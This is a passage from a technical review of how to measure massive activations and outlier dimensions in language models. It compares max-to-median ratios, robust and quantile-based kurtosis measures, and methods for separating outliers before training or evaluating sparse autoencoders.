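Papers differ in which activations they use to compute the maximum-to-median ratio. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues take the maximum and the median over all tokens and dimensions at a layer. He and colleagues compute the ratio for each token, then usually average over tokens. The choice can change the result by more than a factor of two. In Qwen3-8B, the largest activation is about 5,630 times the median of its own token, but more than 12,000 times the median of the whole layer.

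Averaging the ratios over tokens also makes the result sensitive to outliers. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which one sink token has a ratio of 10,000 and the others have a ratio of 10. The mean is about 20, which describes none of the tokens. The median is 10 and the maximum is 10,000. He and colleagues mention both as alternatives to the mean. Reporting them together would help distinguish a massive activation on one token, which raises only the maximum, from a dimension that is large on every token, which raises both.

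He and colleagues describe their ratio as highly correlated with RMS kurtosis, as one would expect, since both increase when one dimension outgrows the others. But one can change a lot while the other barely changes. If there are 768 dimensions, all of size 1 except for one of size 100, the ratio is 100 and the RMS kurtosis is 662. Raising the large dimension to 1,000 multiplies the ratio by ten, but RMS kurtosis only reaches 767, since it cannot exceed 768. With ten dimensions of size 100 and the rest of size 1, the ratio is still 100 but the RMS kurtosis is only 76. The ratio is better at showing how large the extreme is, while RMS kurtosis responds to how many dimensions share it.

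The max-to-median ratio has a robust denominator, but its numerator is the maximum, so a single glitch token or faulty reading can distort the ratio as badly as it distorts kurtosis.

In practice the maximum varies less than this suggests, because massive activations hardly depend on the text. Over 100 texts, Sun and colleagues found that the largest activation in LLaMA-2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and in LLaMA-2-13B it varied by about 1%. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues averaged over ten texts per model, and their ratios had a coefficient of variation of 4% to 7%.

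Replacing the maximum with a high quantile would make the whole ratio robust, but the ratio would no longer detect massive activations. In LLaMA-2-7B, the 99th percentile is 5.5 times the median and would be the same if the model had no massive activations.

### Standard scores from the MAD

A robust z-score gives a value's distance from the median in scaled MADs, rather than from the mean in standard deviations. When activations centre on zero, their median magnitude equals their MAD, so the largest activation's robust z-score is the max-to-median ratio divided by 1.4826. For LLaMA-2-7B, this score is about 8,800.

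In scores based on the mean and standard deviation, the largest activations mask the moderately large ones. The four largest activations alone raise that layer's standard deviation to about 16. The tenth-largest, 45.7, is therefore less than three standard deviations from the mean, even though it is over 200 times the median. Its robust score is about 154.

The usual cutoffs for robust scores do not transfer to activations either. In LLaMA-2-7B, a cutoff of 3 would correspond to an activation of about 0.9. That is below the top-1% mark, so it would flag more than 400 of the 40,000 activations, while Sun and colleagues count four as massive. The MAD gives a sound scale, but the analyst still has to decide where outliers begin. When more than half the values are identical, as can happen after a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero), the MAD is zero and the score is undefined.

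The contamination detector by Gwak and colleagues uses such scores as one step in a longer calculation. It first compresses each measure m to sign(m) · log(1 + |m|), which shrinks very large values and leaves small ones almost unchanged. It then converts the result to a robust score, using the median and MAD of samples known to be clean, and averages the scores over three measures and all layers. Only the scoring step is robust. Two of the three measures already contain an ordinary standard deviation, and the final step takes a mean, so one layer with an extreme score can still change the result a lot.

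### Outlier dimensions with an extreme median

A median can also identify outlier dimensions. The older rule, by Dettmers and colleagues, uses a fixed limit. Sun and colleagues apply it by counting a dimension as an outlier if its activations exceed 6 in magnitude in more than 25% of layers and on more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA-2-7B and 25 in LLaMA-2-13B, none of which held a massive activation.

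Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed limit with a relative one in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They gave eight models 50,000 passages of about 100 words each and recorded the last layer's activations. They ranked the activations from all dimensions and passages by size and called the top 1% extreme. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median activation over the passages was extreme.

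The rule counts a dimension as an outlier only if at least half of its activations are among the most extreme 1% in the layer. It works at any scale, and a few unusual passages cannot make a dimension qualify. At most 2% of a layer's dimensions can qualify, because each needs extreme activations on at least half the passages and only 1% of all activations are extreme. For Pythia-12B, which has 5,120 dimensions, the limit is 102, and Macocco and colleagues found 36. The counts in the other models ranged from 4 in OPT-13B to 38 in Qwen-14B.

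Some activations are always in the top 1%, but there may be no dimension that meets the rule. If every dimension in a layer varied around zero with the same spread, the extreme activations would be scattered across all the dimensions, and no dimension's median would be extreme.

However, the rule can miss a dimension whose sign varies between passages. If the median uses signed values, as the wording of the rule suggests, a dimension that is 50 on 40% of passages, −50 on another 40% and near zero on the rest has a median near zero and would not qualify, although it is extreme on 80% of passages. Taking the median of the absolute values would fix this. The rule is also unsuited to massive activations, which occur on too few tokens to affect a dimension's median.

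Macocco and colleagues also report average z-scores for the outlier dimensions, ranging from 8.8 in Qwen-14B to 29.1 in OPT-13B. These scores use the ordinary mean and standard deviation, which the outlier dimensions inflate, so MAD-based scores would probably be higher.

### A growth law for the ratio

Because the max-to-median ratio needs no threshold, it can follow a model through training. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues calculated it at 37 or more checkpoints for nine Pythia models and fitted the same type of curve to each of their 188 layers:

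f(t) = A · e^(−λx) · log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀

t is the training step, A sets the height of the curve, λ its decay rate, γ the time scale, t₀ the starting offset and K the level it finally approaches. The logarithm makes the ratio rise quickly and then more slowly, and the exponential eventually brings it back towards K.

The curve peaks where its slope is zero, which gives 1/x = λ log(x). The peak is at x ≈ 5.7 for λ = 0.1 and at x ≈ 190 for λ = 0.001. Because a small λ can place the peak beyond the end of training, the same formula can describe both patterns in the data. In the first and last few layers, the ratio peaked within about 60,000 steps and then declined. In the middle layers, it was usually still rising when training ended at step 143,000.

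The average R² (the share of the variation that the curve accounts for) was 0.984, ranging from 0.93 in the smallest model to 0.996 in the one with 1.4 billion parameters. The formula fits the data well, but this is only weak support for it, because five free parameters can follow almost any smooth curve with one bend, and some layers had only 27 points. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues do not explain why the ratio should take this form.

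They also tried to predict the five parameters from a model's architecture, testing on a fifth of the layers. The best R² was 0.85 for K and 0.66 for λ, but only 0.06 for γ, which largely determines when the peak comes. The data cover only nine models with similar designs. The split also appears to have been by layer, so the training data probably included neighbouring layers from the same models, which would make prediction easier than for a new model.

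### When the ratio rises and the maximum falls

The growth law describes a ratio, which can rise because its numerator grows or because its denominator shrinks. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues use "massive activations" as shorthand for this ratio, which makes it easy to misread the law as a description of how the activations themselves grow.

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) trained an eight-layer model with 51 million parameters for 40,000 steps and measured the sink token's activations every 50 steps. At layer 5, the ratio of the largest activation to the median rose steadily to about 400, and the growth law fitted it with an R² of 0.999. The largest activation itself peaked near step 20,000 and then declined, but the ratio kept rising because the median fell faster.

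Most of layer 5 had shrunk along with its largest activation. Of its 398 sizeable dimensions, 382 rose and then declined. McClendon and colleagues traced the shrinking median to weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. They took a checkpoint from near the peak and continued training it with and without weight decay. With weight decay and a constant learning rate, the median fell by 11% while the largest activation levelled off, whereas the median kept rising without weight decay. An 11% fall in the median raises the ratio of the largest activation to the median by 12% even if the largest activation doesn't change, so the effect of weight decay on the whole layer can be mistaken for growth in one activation.

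The ratio is still the right quantity for some purposes. Suppose we store a token's activations as 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, scaled so that the largest activation becomes 127. Anything below half a step rounds to zero. If the ratio is above 254, the median is below half a step, so more than half of the activations become zero. At a ratio of 400, for example, this happens whether the maximum rose or the median fell. To study how a massive activation develops, however, we have to plot the maximum and median separately.

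### Isolation

The ratio also doesn't show how the activations between the largest and the median are distributed. The same ratio could come from one activation far above the rest or from a long, gradual series. McClendon and colleagues distinguish these cases with a measure they call isolation. They take the sink token's 15 largest activations, divide each by the next largest, and report the largest result.

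Suppose a token's largest activations have sizes 100, 90, 80, 2 and 1.9, and the rest decline slowly. Its isolation is 40, the ratio of 80 to 2. If another token's sizes are 100, 80, 64, 51 and so on, each 80% of the one before, its isolation is 1.25. The two tokens could still have the same max-to-median ratio. The position of the gap also identifies a group of large activations (three, in the first example) without a threshold in absolute units. This method can't identify a group of more than 14, because isolation uses only the 15 largest activations.

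In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the ratio had largely settled by about step 10,000, while isolation rose from near 1 to about 17 by the end of training and was still growing. The activations thus became large early, but a clear gap between the leading group and the rest opened only much later. McClendon and colleagues also trained their own models on far less text, and isolation stayed low in those models.

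Sun and colleagues' figures show a similar contrast between models, although they pool all the tokens in a text. LLaMA-2-7B is more extreme than LLaMA-2-13B by max-to-median ratio (about 13,000 versus 3,200), but the large activations are more cleanly separated in the 13B model. The biggest drop among its five largest activations is a factor of 15 (from 781 to 51), compared with a factor of 3 in the 7B model (from 477 to 157).

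### Tail measures built from quantiles

*On More Robust Estimation of Skewness and Kurtosis* (Kim and White, 2003) reviews three replacements for kurtosis that measure how heavy the tails are without raising anything to the fourth power. In the table, Q(0.25) is the 25% quantile and so on, and U and L are the averages of the highest and lowest 5% or 50% of the values, respectively.

| Measure | Formula | Gaussian value |
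|---|---|---:|
| Moors | [Q(7/8) − Q(5/8) + Q(3/8) − Q(1/8)] / [Q(6/8) − Q(2/8)] | 1.23 |
| Crow–Siddiqui | [Q(0.975) − Q(0.025)] / [Q(0.75) − Q(0.25)] | 2.91 |
| Hogg | [U(5%) − L(5%)] / [U(50%) − L(50%)] | 2.59 |

The Crow–Siddiqui measure is the easiest to interpret. It divides the width of the middle 95% of the data by the width of the middle 50%, so heavier tails give a higher value. (Kim and White print a plus sign in the numerator, which would give zero for any symmetric distribution. Their Gaussian value matches the minus sign.)

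L-kurtosis, which J. R. M. Hosking introduced in 1990, takes a different approach. Draw two values at random. Half the expected gap between them is λ₂, a measure of spread. Now draw four values and sort them from x₁ to x₄. Then

λ₄ = ¼ · E[(x₄ − x₁) − 3(x₃ − x₂)]

where E denotes the expected value, and L-kurtosis is λ₄/λ₂. It compares the gap between the outer two values with three times the gap between the inner two. For a uniform distribution the four values are evenly spaced on average, so the result is 0. For a Gaussian it is 0.123, and it can never exceed 1. *Variable screening based on Gaussian Centered L-moments* (2019) proposes a version that is zero for a Gaussian, which makes departures easier to read.

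Each value enters L-kurtosis only to the first power, so an outlier affects it far less than it affects kurtosis. L-kurtosis still has a breakdown point of zero, because one large enough value can push it as close to 1 as we like.

Kim and White tested the Moors, Crow–Siddiqui and Hogg measures in simulations. They took samples of 50 to 5,000 values and replaced one value in each with an outlier modelled on the stock market crash of 1987, about 49 times the size of the lower quartile. With 1,000 values, the typical excess kurtosis was between 150 and 300, when the true value was between 0 and 6. The outlier did not change the Moors measure. It changed the Crow–Siddiqui measure only in samples of 50, and changed Hogg's slightly in small samples.

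For data centred on zero, their outlier corresponds to a max-to-median ratio of about 49, which is tiny for a transformer. The next table gives calculated values for a token with 4,096 activations and one outlier of a more realistic size. It includes the logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian.

| Measure | Gaussian | Logistic | Gaussian, with one activation at 100 × median | Gaussian, with one activation at 10,000 × median |
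|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kurtosis | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1,134 | 4,093 |
| L-kurtosis | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Hogg | 2.59 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 7.58 |
| Crow–Siddiqui | 2.91 | 3.33 | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Moors | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Max-to-median ratio | 5.6 | 8.7 | 100 | 10,000 |

The Crow–Siddiqui measure gives the same value with and without a massive activation. It was designed to be robust in this way, but that makes it useless for detecting massive activations. The measure uses the 97.5% quantile, and among 4,096 activations, about 102 lie above it. If 50 activations in the upper tail are extreme, the measure rises only to 3.06, and with 100 it rises to 3.73. With 103, the quantile is itself an extreme value, and the measure can become arbitrarily large. The Moors measure doesn't reach this point until about 512 activations in one tail are extreme.

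L-kurtosis and Hogg's measure are compromises, with the drawback that a moderately high value of either can come from one outlier or from slightly heavy tails throughout. For example, a Gaussian token with one activation at 100 times the median has an L-kurtosis of 0.15, which is lower than that of a logistic token with no unusual activation.

### The shape of the bulk

Quantile measures are most useful when a token has a massive activation, because they can still show how its other activations are distributed and kurtosis cannot. One massive activation brings kurtosis close to its maximum of 4,094 whether the other activations are Gaussian or logistic. The Crow–Siddiqui value remains 2.91 for the Gaussian token and 3.33 for the logistic token, a difference several times the sampling error for a single token.

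The early evidence on the bulk of the distribution came from informal studies of small models. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a January 2023 post by the AI safety company Conjecture, showed histograms of the residual stream in GPT-2 medium after the attention step of blocks 0 and 10. The activations looked nearly Gaussian apart from some extreme outliers. Conjecture attributed the near-Gaussian shape partly to the central limit theorem, by which sums of many small independent contributions tend towards a Gaussian. However, the comparison was by eye, and a logistic curve is hard to tell from a Gaussian in a histogram because the two differ mainly in the tails.

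Another researcher tested the claim in late 2024 by fitting a range of standard distributions to each layer of three GPT-2 and three Pythia models. In the Pythia models, the logistic distribution or a closely related one fitted best in 85% of cases. In the GPT-2 models, a distribution with still heavier tails fitted best in 37% of cases. The plots also showed small secondary peaks on both sides of the main one, so the researcher described the activations as mixtures dominated by a logistic distribution. Some of these peaks may come from outlier dimensions, since a dimension that stays near the same large value on every token would produce a small peak.

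Sun and colleagues' quantiles allow a rough check on larger models. The top-1% mark is 3.8 times the median for a Gaussian and 4.8 times for a logistic distribution. The ratio is about 4.8 in LLaMA-2-13B, 5.5 in LLaMA-2-7B and 10 in Mixtral-8x7B. The published figures have only one decimal place, but even with the largest possible rounding error, all three ratios would be above 4, so the bulk has heavier tails than a Gaussian in each model.

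All these studies pool activations from different tokens and dimensions, so the heavy tails they report don't imply that any one token or dimension has heavy tails. If every dimension were exactly Gaussian but some varied more than others, the pooled activations would still have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Calculating the quantiles for each dimension separately would show how much of the heavy tails comes from pooling.

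## The case for separating the outliers before summarising

Pooling mixes dimensions with different spreads. It also mixes ordinary activations, which change with the text, with massive activations, which hardly change. Researchers who separate the outliers first describe each group on its own, because they think a single statistic, even a robust one, would either describe only one group or blur the two together.

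Suppose 99% of a layer's tokens have activation vectors of length 1 and the other 1% have vectors of length 50. The mean length is 1.49 and the median is 1. The ratio of the largest length to the median is 50, and it would still be 50 if 10% of the vectors were that long. None of these statistics shows both how long the outliers are and how common they are, but reporting each group's length and share of the tokens does.

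Separating the outliers also helps when they would affect an analysis before any robust statistic is computed. Principal component analysis finds the directions with the most variance, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features by minimising squared error. Squaring gives large values extra weight, so the outliers influence the directions and features themselves, and reporting a median afterwards doesn't undo that.

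### One direction with most of the variance

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for this view. Delisle and Tan collected residual-stream activations from the middle layer of ten models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. The first principal component (PC1) accounted for between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance.

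Very few tokens can produce such a share. Suppose a fraction p of the tokens lies at distance M from all the others, in one direction. The variance along that direction is p(1 − p)M². If the variance in all other directions adds up to B, PC1's share is

w = p(1 − p)M² / [p(1 − p)M² + B]

In GPT-2, about 1.4% of the tokens have very long vectors, and w is 96.9%. These figures fit the formula if M is about 47 times √B, the typical size of everything outside PC1. PC1 then measures little more than the length of a token's vector. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found an absolute correlation above 0.999 between a token's position along PC1 and its vector's length.

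### The dominance factor

Researchers usually judge an SAE by the share of the variance it explains. The remainder is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance. PC1 is perpendicular to everything else, so both quantities split into two parts. Let V₁ and E₁ be the variance and the error along PC1, and V₂ and E₂ the variance and the error outside it. Since w = V₁/(V₁ + V₂),

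FVU = (E₁ + E₂)/(V₁ + V₂) = w · E₁/V₁ + (1 − w) · E₂/V₂

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, and the error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. If we set E₁ to zero, we get

E₂/V₂ ≈ FVU · 1/(1 − w)

The reported error understates the error outside PC1 by the dominance factor, 1/(1 − w). The measured ratios matched this factor to within 0.2%.

Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case. If its total variance is scaled to 100,000, PC1 holds 99,888 and everything else holds 112, which gives a dominance factor of 100,000/112, or about 890. The SAE leaves 37 unexplained. That is only 0.037% of the total, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance, but it is equal to 33% of the variance outside PC1. A reconstruction that copied PC1 and replaced everything else with its average would already score 99.89%, leaving only 0.11 percentage points to show how well an SAE reconstructs the rest.

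| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAE has the lowest total error of the five SAEs and the Gemma SAE has the highest, but the Qwen SAE has the highest error outside PC1.

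Delisle and Tan trained these SAEs themselves, without treating outliers specially. The problem is smaller in most SAEs released by other groups. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, error outside PC1 was typically only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total. Standard practice with these SAEs already separates the outliers to some extent. Users of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave out the marker that opens each text, and OpenAI's SAEs rescale every token's vector before encoding it. When Delisle and Tan measured one of OpenAI's SAEs on the original scale, the ratio was 10.9 instead of 1.03. Leaving out the opening marker isn't always enough, since Gemma Scope 2 follows the same practice and had a typical ratio of 2.1.

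### Features that change with the seed

PC1 also affects which features look important. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs per model with different seeds, allowing at most 64 active features per token. They counted a feature as shared if another run contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. To measure a feature's importance, they set it to zero in the reconstruction and recorded how much the language model's loss rose.

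In the seven models where PC1 explained at least 93% of the variance, the 50 most important features recurred across runs less often than the average feature. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call bypass, is to subtract each activation's PC1 part, train the SAE on what remains, and add the PC1 part back to the output. They also tried dropping features partly aligned with PC1 from the importance ranking, which needs no retraining. The table shows the percentage of features that recur in another run.

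| Model | All features | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned features dropped | Top 50, PC1 removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
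| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

The gains are large where PC1 dominates and small in the two Gemma models, where PC1 accounts for less of the variance. Removing a random direction does not have this effect. In a related experiment on Pythia-1.4B with crosscoders (SAEs that rebuild two sets of activations at once), 83% to 93% of the top 50 recurred with PC1 removed, compared with 1% to 3% with a random direction removed.

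PC1 itself is well defined, so the instability must come from how the SAE rebuilds it. Let v be the unit vector along PC1 and u any unit vector perpendicular to it. Consider two features with the directions

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If two features with directions v cos θ + u sin θ and v cos θ − u sin θ both have strength a/(2 cos θ), they add up to exactly a · v because the u parts cancel. This works for any u and any θ between 0° and 90°, so each run can learn different features. Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. They found 38 to 106 in each model, about 1% of the active features, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred in another run.

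Because of this cancellation, an importance score that removes one feature at a time overstates what each tile contributes. At θ = 80°, removing both features leaves a squared error of a², but removing only one leaves 8.3a², because nothing then cancels the u part of the remaining feature. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, removing only the part of a top feature outside PC1 produced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 71%.

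The SAE's training objective is also a cause. It limits how many features are active but not how strong they are, so one feature aligned with PC1 and a pair of tiles satisfy it equally well. Delisle and Tan added a penalty on strength, which should favour aligned features because they don't need to be as strong. In GPT-2, they did this without removing PC1, and sharing among the top 50 features rose from 6.4% to 94.9% with about the same reconstruction accuracy. The theory explains only part of this result. Features with intermediate alignment increased from about 65 per run to about 1,300 and still made up 73% of the top 50, but most of them now recurred.

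The result also depends on how one measures importance. If one replaces a GPT-2 feature's non-zero values with values it takes elsewhere, instead of setting them to zero, 83% of the top 50 features recur even with PC1 in place. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change raises that figure to only 27.5%, compared with 95.5% when PC1 is removed.

The new rankings are more useful for some purposes. In one test, Delisle and Tan edited five of the top 50 features to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they dropped the aligned features, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 64% to 65% under every ranking. Removing PC1 changed the performance of classifiers built on 20 SAE features by less than one percentage point on average. It also left the dictionary as a whole about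 as unstable as before in most models, with 44% to 68% of all features recurring.

### Dropping tokens

Removing PC1 is only one way to separate the outliers. Since massive activations often occur at the first token, many researchers leave that token out. Delisle and Tan recalculated PC1's share of the variance after excluding it.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
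| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no opening marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token solves the problem in GPT-2 but does almost nothing in Qwen-2.5-7B. About 1.9% of Qwen's tokens have very long vectors, but first tokens make up only about 1.3% of the sample. If the remaining 0.6% lie as far out as the others, the formula for w implies that PC1's share without the first tokens should still be 99.7%, matching the table. The two Llama rows show that the result can also vary within one model, depending on whether the software puts a special marker before the text. The outliers sit almost entirely on the marker when it is present, but many sit on later tokens when it is absent.

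PC1's share of the variance also depends on text length, since longer texts contain proportionally fewer first tokens. For Pythia-160M, it was 88% with 128-token texts, 67% with 512 tokens and 33% with 2,049, so a reported share is hard to interpret without the text length.

A more general method is to drop every token whose vector is unusually long, wherever it occurs. Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen3-8B-Base, was trained this way, but its cutoff was not published. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. At layer 7, all three removed the same 0.8% of tokens and reduced PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. At layer 30, the two lower cutoffs removed 0.8% of tokens and reduced the share from 75% to 8%, while the cutoff of 20 removed none. One of the layer-30 SAEs left 7% of the variance of all tokens unexplained, but 28% of the variance of the remaining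 tokens after either of the lower cutoffs.

The mean needs recalculating after such a filter. In GPT-2, the 1.4% of tokens that are 47 times the typical size pull the mean about 0.66√B away from the ordinary tokens. With the old mean, every ordinary token therefore appears displaced along PC1. The squared displacement is 0.44B, so PC1 seems to hold 0.44/1.44, or about 30%, of the ordinary tokens' variance. Delisle and Tan's error figures for ordinary tokens in GPT-2 imply nearly the same share (31%), but PC1 held only 3.9% when they dropped the first tokens and refitted it.

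Filtering is safer in evaluation than in training. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE without the long vectors, and it did slightly better than the standard one on ordinary tokens. But on all tokens, its error was 3.5 times the total variance, because it had never learned to reconstruct the long vectors.

### Winsorising, and a study that found only 9%

Instead of dropping tokens, one can winsorise the dimensions with the highest variance, which means pulling values beyond a limit back to that limit. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, did this for eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They wanted to check two measures of how widely activations spread over different directions. One was the participation ratio,

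PR = (1/K) · (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component and K is the number of components. This is the reciprocal of He and colleagues' RMS kurtosis, applied to centred activations in the coordinates of the principal components. It is 1 when all directions vary equally and 1/K when one direction has all the variance.

The largest dimension held about 9% of the variance on average (1% to 17% across models), and the top five held about 19%. When Chakraborty and colleagues winsorised those five to within three standard deviations of the mean, the ranking of the models did not change.

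The 9% figure seems hard to reconcile with Delisle and Tan's 99.9%. The choice of models can't explain the gap, since both studies include a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The choice of tokens probably doesn't explain it either. Chakraborty and colleagues sampled 2,048 tokens from 100 texts cut to 100 tokens each, so the sample should contain about 20 first tokens, enough to dominate the variance at a middle layer.

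Much of the difference comes from which layer was measured. By default, Chakraborty and colleagues measured the last layer, where massive activations have usually faded. Delisle and Tan tracked PC1's share of the variance through the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. It was 5% at the input, 93% after the fourth layer, 78% after the tenth and 64% after the last. After the final normalisation it was only 6%, and common software returns the last layer's activations in that normalised form. Chakraborty and colleagues' layer-by-layer results agree. In all eight models, the participation ratio in the middle layers was at its minimum of 1/K, which means nearly all the variance lay in one direction.

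The rest of the difference may come from measuring a dimension rather than a direction. PC1 can point between the axes, so if it accounts for 90% of the variance and spreads evenly over ten dimensions, it contributes only 9% to each. No single dimension can have more variance than PC1, which is by definition the direction with the most, so a figure of 9% for the largest dimension is only a lower limit for PC1.

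The test shows that a few dimensions do not determine the models' ranking at the last layer, but the same treatment would probably fail in the middle layers. Suppose one token in a hundred has the value M in some dimension and the others are at zero. The standard deviation is about 0.1M, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is about 0.31M. Winsorising at this limit reduces the dimension's variance by about 90%, but if the dimension held 99.9% of the total variance, it still holds 99.0%. If one token in ten has the value M, that value is exactly at the limit and winsorising changes nothing. A limit based on the MAD would avoid this masking problem.

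### Averaging in blocks

Median-of-means estimators can estimate a variance or another second moment without identifying any outliers. They divide the tokens into blocks, average the squared values within each block, and take the median of the block averages. A few extreme tokens distort only the blocks they fall into, and those blocks have little effect on the median as long as they are fewer than half.

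With transformer activations, the block size determines whether the median-of-means estimate describes ordinary tokens or all tokens. In GPT-2, if we set the squared size of an ordinary token to 1, that of a sink token is about 2,200, and the mean over all tokens is about 32. In random blocks of 10 tokens, about 87% of the blocks contain no sink, so the estimate is 1. In random blocks of 200, the median block contains three sinks, so the estimate is about 34. The estimate switches at about 49 tokens per block, when half the blocks contain a sink. If each block is a complete text with one sink at the start, the sink raises every block's mean, so the method offers no protection against outliers.

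The method suits data with rare extremes that fall at random, when the goal is a stable estimate of the overall mean. Sink tokens occur in predictable places, so it is simpler to identify them directly. Estimating a covariance matrix this way is also harder, because taking the median of each entry separately can produce a matrix that implies a negative variance in some direction.

### Measuring size and structure separately

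Separation can also apply to the description of the outliers themselves. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, measured how large outliers are separately from where they occur, using three quantities:

- Size is the average absolute activation of the largest dimension over all tokens, divided by the median of that average across dimensions.
- Persistence is the share of layers in which the same dimension is the largest.
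- Start-token concentration is the dimension's size on the first token divided by its size over all tokens.

Vemula tested whether outliers arise because the residual stream has to serve as both working memory and final answer. He built a transformer with two streams. Layers can write to and erase from a scratch stream, but they can only add to a protected stream, from which the model reads its output. For comparison, he trained a standard transformer and one that normalises the queries and keys in attention. The table gives the results for models with 290 million parameters, all with similar loss.

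| Stream from which the model reads its output | Size | Persistence | Start-token concentration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 28.3 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 0.58 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 0.96 | 4.69 |

A single measure of outlier strength would have missed several differences between these models. Normalising the queries and keys shrank the outlier by nearly as much as adding the protected stream, but the outlier almost avoided the first token with normalisation and favoured it with the protected stream. Compared with the standard model, the protected stream reduced the outlier's size by three quarters and more than tripled its concentration on the first token. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream made the outlier slightly smaller, but also more persistent and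 more concentrated.

Vemula concludes that the model rebuilt the usual massive activation in the protected stream, and that massive activations therefore probably serve a function. The results are weaker evidence for this than for measuring size and structure separately. In the standard model, concentration was 1.01, so its largest dimension was about as large on other tokens as on the first, which is the pattern of an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation on a sink token. The size measure also averages over tokens, which dilutes rare extremes. If a dimension has size 1,000 on the first of 1,000 tokens and size 1 on the others, its average is only 2, while its start-token concentration is 500. A concentration of 3.36 is modest by comparison. The 290-million-parameter models also predicted text worse than the 160-million-parameter ones (a perplexity of about 56 against 41), which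 suggests they were undertrained.

### What separation can hide

Every method of separating outliers requires the researcher to choose where they begin. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base the choice hardly mattered, because a wide gap separated the outliers from the other values. At layer 30, cutoffs of 10 and 20 gave very different results. Trying several cutoffs is therefore worthwhile, as is measuring the gap directly, which McClendon and colleagues do with isolation. For Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan varied the number of principal components they removed. Sharing among the top 50 features rose from 4% to 86% when they removed the first component, and stayed between 74% and 90% when they removed 2 to 50 components.

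Every set of activations has a first principal component (PC1), so PC1 is not always an outlier direction. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance, and removing it lowered the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 96% to 92%.

The removed part may also matter, depending on the question. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content", but replacing each token's PC1 value with the average raises Qwen-2.5-7B's loss from 2.6 to 8.4. PC1 can also carry information about the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear regression on the full activations explained 55% of the variation in how surprising the next token was, but only 19% with PC1 removed. Much of that difference may come from the start of each text, where the next token is hard to predict. By contrast, removing PC1 from the full activations changed the average accuracy of classifying texts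 by topic or sentiment by less than 0.2 percentage points in all eight models tested.

A report should therefore give results from both before and after the separation, along with the shares of tokens and variance removed. Giving only one result can be misleading, as in Delisle and Tan's test of whitening, which rescales the principal components to have roughly equal variance before training. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the SAE's error outside PC1 by 39%, slightly more than removing PC1 did, but raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE.

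## How far one dimension or one token moves each measure

The arguments for kurtosis, medians and separation all depend on how strongly one extreme activation affects a summary statistic. This effect is simple to calculate and depends on the size of the activation, the width of the model and whether one averages over tokens or dimensions first.

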